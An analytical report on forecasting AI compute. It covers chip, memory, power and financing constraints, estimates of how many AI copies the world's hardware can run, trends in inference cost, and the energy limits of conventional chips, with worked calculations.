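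Demand does not appear close to saturation. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has an estimate of the total for all providers, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model has been growing 3.4-fold a year. But some of the growth in tokens processed may come from smaller models that need less computing per token, so a tenfold rise does not necessarily require ten times as much hardware. Epoch AI does not know the average size of the models behind these totals and calls its comparison highly uncertain.

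It seems reasonable to assume that cheaper computing will not reduce spending on hardware over the next few years, because buyers already want more chips than they can get. There is much less evidence about later decades. A sensible middle case for that period is that spending stays at a constant share of the economy, and the low case is that its share falls.

### Packaging and memory

When chips are scarce, extra spending partly raises prices instead of output, so multiplying a larger budget by last year's computing per dollar overestimates the amount of hardware installed. The supply of parts limits output, and the scarcest part has changed about once a year.

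The first shortage was in advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's logic to its memory. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the dense wiring between them. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for this step, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded that capacity, which industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased during 2025, so it was at its worst for about a year.

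High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit in 2025. It consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. Newer AI chips also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

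The four chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. But higher memory prices do not raise chip prices very much. Components cost roughly a quarter of what buyers paid for AI chips in 2025, and memory made up around three fifths of that component cost. If memory became 50% more expensive and chipmakers passed on the full increase, chips would cost about 8% more. Memory shortages are a larger problem, because chipmakers cannot finish a chip without memory.

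Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027, though software could shorten it. In March 2026, Google presented TurboQuant, a method that reduces the memory AI models need, and memory makers' share prices briefly fell. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* nevertheless reports that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is likely to exceed supply.

The next shortage may be in the logic chips themselves. In 2025 the four designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. But if AI chip production grew 65% a year, as Dean assumed, and wafer capacity grew 15%, AI chips would need all of the world's advanced wafers in about six years. Chipmakers would face much higher prices long before then. Dean expected wafer limits to slow production growth to about 25% a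 year after 2027. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and its customers are still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

### Electric power

Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved about as fast as their computing power per dollar, so a dollar spent on them adds about as many watts of demand as before. If watts per dollar stay constant and spending grows 70% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips doubles about every 16 months.

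AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Dean forecast 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027, of which 50 would be in the United States, or about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI system of 2030 would use two million chips and 9 gigawatts if past trends continued, which suggests how much a single site might need.

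A national percentage can understate the problem, because power has to reach a particular building on time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he might have chips in storage with no finished building to plug them into, in remarks collected by the investor Tunguz. Still, the record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So power is delaying some projects but has not yet stopped overall growth. Unlike the memory shortage, the power shortage has no forecast end date.

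Power would be a much weaker limit if spending levelled off. If chips last five years and watts per dollar stay constant, flat spending leads to flat power demand after five years, because each retired chip frees as much power as its replacement needs. Computing capacity would keep growing because the replacement does more computation per watt. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much per watt as the A100 of 2020. An owner who cannot get more electricity can still add capacity by replacing old chips early.

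### Financing

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for data centres from the cash their businesses produced. Since mid-2023, the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 23% a year, while their cash capex has grown about 70% a year. Epoch AI calculates that if these trends continue, capex will exceed operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing capex at this pace after that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

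The date differs widely between companies. On current trends, Oracle has already passed it, Alphabet will reach it in early 2027 and Microsoft will reach it in the third quarter of 2028. A company can pass the date and still make a profit, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life. All five companies remain profitable.

Sources disagree about whether money is already the main constraint. The Information, introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital as the primary bottleneck and cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The three companies on the panel rent out computing power and have much less cash flow than Microsoft or Alphabet, so they are likely to run short of money first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the expansion of Anthropic, the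 developer of the Claude models, to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which made it much easier for the company to commit to large purchases. Few other buyers have revenue growing nearly as fast.

Financing looks like the firmest of these limits over a longer period, because new factories can relieve a memory shortage but spending cannot outgrow income indefinitely. If the five companies' capex slowed to the 23% growth rate of their cash flow, other buyers did the same, and chips kept improving at their long-run rate, the stock would eventually grow about 69% a year. That is about half the growth rate implied by the current capex trend.

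The leading AI developers can postpone the effect by taking a larger share of the world's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working hardware. If two companies start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's computing power triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five.

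After that, they could not grow much faster than the world as a whole. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require total capex to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A forecast of copies at a single company can therefore extend the recent fourfold trend for a few years, but should then follow the slower growth of the world's stock of hardware.

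## Estimating how many copies the hardware can run

The number of AI copies that a stock of chips can run depends on how much computing each copy needs. There are at least three ways to estimate this need, and for the same chips they give numbers of copies that differ by a factor of several hundred. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares all three and is the source of Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million "digital workers".

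### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI produces a day in two ways, the first of which starts from the hardware. OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference deliver about 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. This gives an estimate of 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

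The second estimate starts from customer usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Outside programs that call the models directly add perhaps another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The agreement between them is encouraging, although the first method measures what the chips could produce and the second measures what customers asked for. Epoch AI also compared its result with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that Google's total very likely includes the text that users send in, which weakens the comparison.

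Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, roughly the speed of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, the chips could run about 6 million copies at once. Converting copies into workers also requires an assumption about how many tokens are equivalent to one day of human work.

### Three ways to define a worker

The simplest approach is to assume that each copy works at the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

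This estimate assumes that a token from GPT-5 accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI points out that the comparison depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but it needs many more on some programming tasks.

A second approach counts the tokens a system needs to do a person's work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has timed people on software tasks and run AI systems on the same ones. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

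The second approach is the better guide to useful output, at least for software. It also shows why workers and copies are different units. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes 100,000 tokens in 48 minutes and a million in eight hours. At the upper end, eight copies would have to work in parallel to keep up with one person, and not every task can be divided that way.

The third approach divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times as large. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, and the figure in the study's abstract is "tens of millions", so the factor may be left over from an earlier draft.

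Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the brain calculation assumes that each worker runs day and night, while the 7 million work eight-hour days. If its workers are also counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000, a twentieth of 7 million.

| Method | What one worker needs | Workers on eight-hour days | The same work done nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 26 million |
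| Tokens per task | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 0.8 to 8 million |
| Brain estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 350,000 | About 100,000 |

The brain method gives such a low count because GPT-5 needs at most about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write at human thinking speed, a two-hundredth of the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The method also ignores software, so its answer stays the same however efficient the models become. Estimates for the brain also vary enormously. OpenAI's chips could run about 4 million brains using Moravec's figure, and about 340 using the top of AI Impacts' range. The brain method is suitable only for forecasts about a future system that would need as much computing as a brain.

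Epoch AI's median of 7 million combines the first two methods and leaves out the one based on the brain. Its 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, mostly because of three guesses. The size of GPT-5 and the utilisation of the chips are each uncertain by a factor of six. For the number of tokens in a day's work, the thinking-speed figure and the highest METR figure differ by a factor of 33. More data on chip sales would not narrow any of these. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's hardware had grown from 1.1 million to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. On the same assumptions, that would raise the median to about 11 million, a small change compared with the interval.

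### What the count leaves out

Seven million digital workers could not fill 7 million jobs, because most jobs include some tasks that GPT-5 can't do. If a system can handle 60% of the hours in a job, people still have to work the other 40%, however many copies are available.

Long conversations and working sessions also reduce the number of copies the hardware can run. While a language model writes, the chip stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and reads them all back before it produces the next one. Epoch AI estimated the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By its figures, the stored numbers take up about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. At the same rate, they would take up about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens.

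| Input per request | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The number of copies falls 40-fold across the rows, even though the chips and the model stay the same. Denain and colleagues account for memory only through their range for utilisation, so their estimate is probably too high for agents that work for hours on one project and must keep all of it in context.

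Some attempts fail, and failed attempts use hardware too. According to *Agent economics*, Toby Ord found that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. If H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then for a task of length L:

chance of success = 2^(−L/H)

An agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour tasks. If it starts again after each failure and every attempt runs the full four hours, a four-hour task takes 16 attempts on average, or 64 hours of running time. If someone can split the same task into four one-hour pieces and check each one, each piece takes two attempts on average, or eight hours in total.

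So the cost of a failure depends heavily on how early somebody notices it, and that cost shrinks as systems improve. *Agent economics* puts H at 2.5 to 5 hours for the best agents of 2025, doubling about every seven months.

People have to check the digital workers' output unless software can do it. If a person needs six minutes to review an hour of work, one supervisor can keep up with ten digital workers, and 7 million would need 700,000 supervisors. Few organisations could find that many qualified people, so for work that needs human review, the number of copies in use may stay well below the number the chips can run.

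### Checking the estimate against other counts

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed used prices to estimate how many workers AI could replace. In METR's tests, AI models did 13 hours' worth of human labour for about $80, or roughly $6 per hour. Amazon's cloud service charged twice that for an hour on an H100, so Milkweed concluded that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work. The world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people if every chip were used only for inference.

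The estimate depends on the rental price used. In January 2026, an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour. At that price, $6 pays for three hours on the chip instead of half an hour, and the count falls to about 1.3 million. But the price of using a model includes the seller's profit. If half of the $6 is profit, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, the count rises to about 2.7 million.

A blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimates that the world's hardware could run 6.8 million AI agents in early 2026. It assumes that each agent writes 100 tokens a second, that 3.6 million Nvidia H200s or their equivalent are used for inference, and that each group of eight chips produces 1,500 tokens a second. The post also estimates about 8 million agents based on AI companies' revenue and 15.4 million based on the available electricity.

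The three results are less alike than they seem, because the revenue calculation assumes each agent is paid for 40 hours a week, while the chip calculation reserves hardware for each agent around the clock. If agents shared the chips and each worked 40 hours a week, the 6.8 million would become about 29 million. The count also depends heavily on the assumed speed of the hardware. The post assumes 375 tokens a second per chip before allowing for idle capacity, while Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 on GB200s is about 5,600. A GB200 is faster than an H200, but not nearly 15 times as fast, so much of the difference comes from assumptions about the model and how efficiently it runs.

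Newer work by Epoch AI bases its estimate on the supply of memory. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 study by Jason Li, which finds that the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open models.

Li's range is low compared with the 2025 estimate for OpenAI, which was six million copies on 480,000 H100 equivalents, or about 13 copies per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 171 million copies would need 13 million H100 equivalents, fewer than the 20 million that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. The newest agents in Li's study therefore need much more hardware each than GPT-5 does in the OpenAI estimate, probably because they run larger models and keep more text in memory.

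| Estimate | Hardware | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Workers on eight-hour days | 7 million |
| Milkweed | All the world's AI chips, end of 2024 | Workers running nonstop | 8 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 60% of the world's AI chips, early 2026 | Agents at 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |
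| Epoch AI | Chips shipped through 2027 | Agents running the best models at once | 33 to 171 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's chips, end of 2027 | Copies at 50 times human thinking speed | 1 million |

The first three numbers are close together by coincidence. Milkweed's estimate of 8 million is based on eight times as much hardware as Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million for OpenAI. Applying Milkweed's method, which uses half an hour of H100 time per hour of labour, to OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents gives about 3 million workers on eight-hour days. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median but well inside its interval.

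The last row is a forecast from April 2025. Dean expected large efficiency gains by the end of 2027 and specialised inference chips, so the million fast copies depend on progress that had not yet happened. He equated 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at ten words a second. With Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human thinking, the same copies would run at about 79 times human speed.

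The number of agents that developers run for their own work appears far smaller than the capacity estimates, which run to millions. Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in September 2026. At 35 tokens a second each, they would produce about a million tokens a second, or half a percent of OpenAI's estimated output a year earlier. This count leaves out Anthropic's customers, who also use its chips, so it doesn't contradict the capacity estimates. But internal use may catch up quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

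### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

These counts are all for an AI system that stays the same. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, so the same chips can run more copies.

The broadest measurement comes from a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. They took five tests in mathematics, science and games and found the cheapest model that could reach each score on each date. The cost includes every token the model used, so needing ten times as many tokens can offset a low price per token. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

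Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes one of the report's examples, in which OpenAI's o3 model reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. This price drop of around 80-fold a year is at the fast end of the range, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

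| Case | Fall in cost per quarter | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five tests | 47% | 13 |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7 to 9 |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16 to 19 |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75 |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

The last two rows matter most for a long forecast. A count of copies "at GPT-5's level" holds ability fixed, and the cost of a given level of ability falls more slowly as that level gets older. Multiplying the count by 13 every year for a decade would assume that this slowdown stops.

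Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra briefly, until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the price of an answer can then fall much faster than the cost of producing it. The number of copies the hardware can run depends on how much computing each one needs, so the part of the price drop that comes from thinner profits adds no copies.

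Some developers also train their models specifically to do well on well-known tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which are easier to prepare for, so some of the 13-fold decline probably reflects such preparation, though it is unclear how much. The report has only three years of data, and Emberson and Roodman warn against treating the figures as exact.

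Earlier estimates varied even more. Epoch AI compared prices per token and found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one coding test halves every 2.4 months with an ordinary regression, but every month with the variables swapped. Those rates are about 31-fold and 3,200-fold a year, from the same data. Forecasters who see a very fast rate should check which scores it covers and how the line was fitted.

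### Separating software from price

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the 13-fold decline. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, its share on a logarithmic scale is

ln(1.49) / ln(13) = 16%

or about a sixth. At the slower long-run rate of 37%, it is about an eighth. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves 8.7-fold a year for everything else, which includes software efficiency but also competition and training aimed at the tests.

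In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the contribution of software to falling prices. They combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated how the price of running a whole test changed over time for models with the same score. This price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best score for their price. Across all models, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

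Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. After dividing out Rahman's estimate that hardware improves 30% a year, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining price decline, about 3-fold a year, to software. If hardware improves 49% a year instead, the decline due to software is about 2.6-fold a year.

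This is the best available figure for counting copies because it removes most of the change in profit margins. But sellers sometimes charge less than their costs to win customers, and open models can be trained to do well on tests. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price on offer for each model, which usually means slow service with large batches, so fast copies may not have gained as much. They cite an experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which makes it weaker support than it first appears.

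Epoch AI's data fit the lower figure better than its headline figure suggests. Two years after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of achieving that score is falling 4.7-fold a year. Dividing by 1.49 to account for hardware gives 3.2-fold, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. If early profits have mostly disappeared by then, about 3-fold a year looks like a reasonable central estimate for software efficiency gains, and 8.7-fold looks like a high estimate.

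Part of the gain comes from better scheduling of the same model on the same chips. The chips first process a request's whole input at once, which keeps their arithmetic circuits busy. They then write the answer token by token, which mostly uses their memory. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack of 72 GB200s with 869 users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the first stage takes about 0.9 seconds and the second about 1.3. If the rack processes the next group's input while it writes the current group's answers, it finishes a group every 1.3 seconds instead of every 2.2, so it serves 67% more requests.

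In another method, speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output 1.6-fold to 2-fold. Most large providers probably use it already, so they can't get the same gain again. To sustain threefold growth every year, developers must keep finding new methods or keep producing small models that match older large ones. They often train these small models on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation.

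Such gains can be sudden. Three weeks after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest version, Luna, by about 80% and credited more efficient serving, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it used GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the series, to balance the load between machines and to find calculations that the chips could skip or do in parallel.

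Some of Luna's price cut was probably a business decision, because the mid-range version, Terra, became only 20% cheaper and Axios reports that inexpensive Chinese models were putting pressure on prices. If the whole cut had come from lower computing costs, the same chips could run five times as many copies of Luna, so the real increase is probably smaller. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* claims that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold decline in a year, somewhat faster than Epoch AI's average, though OpenAI made the comparison itself.

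### Copies of an old system and copies of the newest one

The best results are getting more expensive, even as older abilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The models became larger and wrote much more text before answering. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models get more accurate on many tasks the longer they think. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

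Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending per question, because scores improved about half as fast with the cost held fixed. The effect was much smaller on their mathematics and programming tests, so this share does not apply to AI progress in general.

Writing more tokens per task does not necessarily reduce the number of copies the chips can run. If a new system writes ten times as many tokens per task with the same computing per token, the chips can run as many copies as before, but each copy takes ten times as long to finish a task. A forecaster estimating the number of copies that can work at human speed has to count the extra tokens as extra computing per copy.

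Suppose the chips can run 10 million copies of today's best system at human working speed. The world's capacity to run a fixed model has been growing 3.4-fold a year. If that continues and software efficiency triples each year, the number of copies with today's ability grows 3.4 × 3 = 10.2-fold a year, to 102 million after one year. If developers instead always run the newest system, and the computing it needs per task triples each year, the number grows only 3.4 / 3 = 1.13-fold, to about 11.3 million.

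| Years from now | Copies with today's ability | Copies of the newest system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 102 million | 11 million |
| 2 | 1.0 billion | 13 million |
| 3 | 10.6 billion | 15 million |

After three years the two counts differ by a factor of about 700, although both use the same chips. The right-hand column assumes the slowest increase in price per task that Gundlach and colleagues found, which may still be too low. They measured prices in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year, so computing per task probably rose faster than the price. If computing per task rose 18-fold a year, the number of newest copies would drop from 10 million to 1.9 million in the first year. No developer could sustain that increase for long, because customers would soon be unable to pay for a task.

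The tenfold growth in the middle column is also much slower than Forethought's 25-fold a year. Forethought's calculation assumes that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If efficiency grew threefold a year instead, the same calculation would give 7.5-fold growth a year.

Forecasts can go wrong when they confuse the number of copies of a model with fixed ability with the number of copies of the best current model. Around 2025, Milkweed estimated that the world's chips could do the work of about 1% of its billion knowledge workers. Milkweed assumed that costs would keep falling tenfold a year, so it expected 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. But *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* put the share at 0.7% in early 2026, even though the stock of chips had tripled in a year. The two estimates use different methods, so this is weak evidence, but the main reason for the gap seems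 clear. Milkweed's growth rate applies to models whose ability stays the same, while the later estimate counts agents that run the best models of 2026.

The same blog post expects developers to put all their efficiency gains into better models until about 2028, and only then to use small, cheap models for routine work. In practice they already do both. Li estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents with the best models, or billions with efficient open ones. If that hardware were split evenly between the two, it would support roughly 17 million to 85 million of the best agents and a billion or more cheaper ones. A company working out how many copies it can put on a problem first has to decide whether the problem needs the best model, because that choice affects the number of copies more than several years of new chips would.

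## Physical and economic limits on cheaper hardware

Long forecasts extend growth rates measured over a few years, so their accuracy depends on how long those rates last. Growth may slow as chips approach the minimum energy an operation requires, or as further improvements cost more than they are worth. The physical limit is probably at least a decade away. Economic limits could slow growth sooner, but their timing is harder to predict.

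### Energy per operation

An H100 at full speed does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips imply about 0.6 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 0.05 per four-bit operation. The Rubin figures include power for the whole site, whereas the H100 figure covers only the chip.

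Physics sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, on the energy needed to erase one bit:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder must reappear as heat. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. The table uses attojoules, which are millionths of a picojoule.

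| Event | Energy in attojoules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.003 |
| Switching a transistor reliably, at the least | 0.4 |
| Switching one of today's most advanced transistors | 30 to 50 |
| Four-bit operation at the estimated limit for conventional chips | 210 |
| Four-bit operation in a Rubin data centre | 50,000 |
| 16-bit operation on an H100 | 700,000 |
| Reading one bit from a separate memory chip | 5,000,000 |

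An ordinary chip cannot run at the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, put the minimum energy for reliable switching at about 0.4 attojoules. Today's best transistors use about a hundred times that. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) says that logic gates, which contain several transistors, typically use 100,000 times the Landauer limit.

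The gap between a switch and a complete operation is larger still. Mamaluy and colleagues explain that one digital multiply-and-add step involves thousands of switches and the wires between them. Better transistors alone therefore can't deliver most of the possible savings. Designers also have to use fewer switches and shorter wires.

### How much further conventional chips can go

Nearly all digital chips use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors discard their stored energy as heat each time they switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. For one four-bit operation, they added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

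energy = Q × n + C × L × w × V²

Q is the heat from one switch, and n is the number of switches. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average wire length, w is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage.

At the middle of each range, 300 switches at 0.17 attojoules each use about 52 attojoules in total. Charging 300 wires, each 49 billionths of a metre long, to a quarter of a volt uses about another 55. Wires would therefore use about as much energy as transistors, and they are hard to improve. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a given length of wire stayed the same from 2007 to 2022.

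Ho and colleagues then drew thousands of random combinations of values from the ranges. One source of energy use often made up most of the total, which raised the typical result to about 210 attojoules per four-bit operation. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, as they assume, a chip at that limit would be 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

The uncertainty is large. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. To convert it into years:

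years = ln(remaining improvement) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Energy efficiency has improved about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* interprets the same study more cautiously, as leaving room for at least a 50-fold improvement. A 50-fold improvement would take about 12 years.

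*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It puts the minimum energy for CMOS chips at around 0.1 picojoules per operation, which would allow a sevenfold improvement over the H100, or less than six years of progress. But Rubin's four-bit operations already use half that much energy, and one of the two studies it cites for this minimum, by Ho and colleagues, gives a far lower one.

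The evidence for a slowdown is better in 16-bit arithmetic. If an H100 accounts for twice its own 700 watts once the rest of the data centre is counted, Rubin does about 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of 22% a year over four years. Much of the remaining progress came from using fewer bits per number, which can't be cut much further. Slower progress would mean that chips reach the limit later, but it would not raise the limit.

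These limits apply to computing per joule, so total computing can keep growing if the electricity supply does. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps the world's computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year by assuming that computers could use 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. That much energy is about 600 times the world's present electricity demand, so the cap has no practical effect on a forecast to 2050.

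### Electricity as a floor on the cost of a copy

Even free chips would need electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip cost nothing, running a copy on it would still cost an eleventh as much as before.

A copy that needs 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, run on H100s at 20% utilisation, uses about 11 watts, roughly as much as an LED bulb. The electricity costs a tenth of a cent per hour, and the chip adds about one cent per hour. Electricity is therefore unlikely to make a useful copy too expensive to run, though it limits how many copies a fixed budget can support.

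Electricity would make up a larger share of total cost once energy efficiency improved more slowly than price-performance. The next table assumes that chips keep giving 37% more computing per dollar each year, that energy efficiency grows 40% a year until it reaches its limit, and that electricity prices stay constant.

| Remaining gain in energy efficiency, from the H100 | Years until the limit | Computing per dollar after 25 years, with electricity |
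|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (two standard deviations low) | 6 | 90 times |
| 41-fold (one standard deviation low) | 11 | 390 times |
| 207-fold (central estimate) | 16 | 1,300 times |
| 1,040-fold (one standard deviation high) | 21 | 2,300 times |
| No limit | None | 2,700 times |

On the central estimate, electricity costs halve the gain over 25 years. The effect would come earlier for a company that makes its own chips, because it pays less for hardware, so electricity is a larger share of its costs. Cheaper power would delay the effect.

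Fast copies have a higher minimum energy use because they share memory reads with fewer other copies. Reading a 16-bit parameter from memory takes about 80 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take only 1.4. In a batch of 280 copies, each copy's share of the reading is about 0.3 picojoules. A copy that runs alone uses the full 80, so its electricity use depends mostly on memory reads, which better arithmetic circuits don't make more efficient.

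### The cost of factories and process nodes

Each new process node needs a more expensive factory. The consulting firm IBS estimates, according to TechSpot, that a plant making 50,000 2-nanometre wafers a month costs about $28 billion, $8 billion more than one for 3-nanometre wafers. Over five years of full output, the building and equipment cost about $9,300 per 2-nanometre wafer, compared with about $6,700 per 3-nanometre wafer.

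A new node makes transistors cheaper only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer:

new cost per transistor / old cost = wafer price ratio / density ratio

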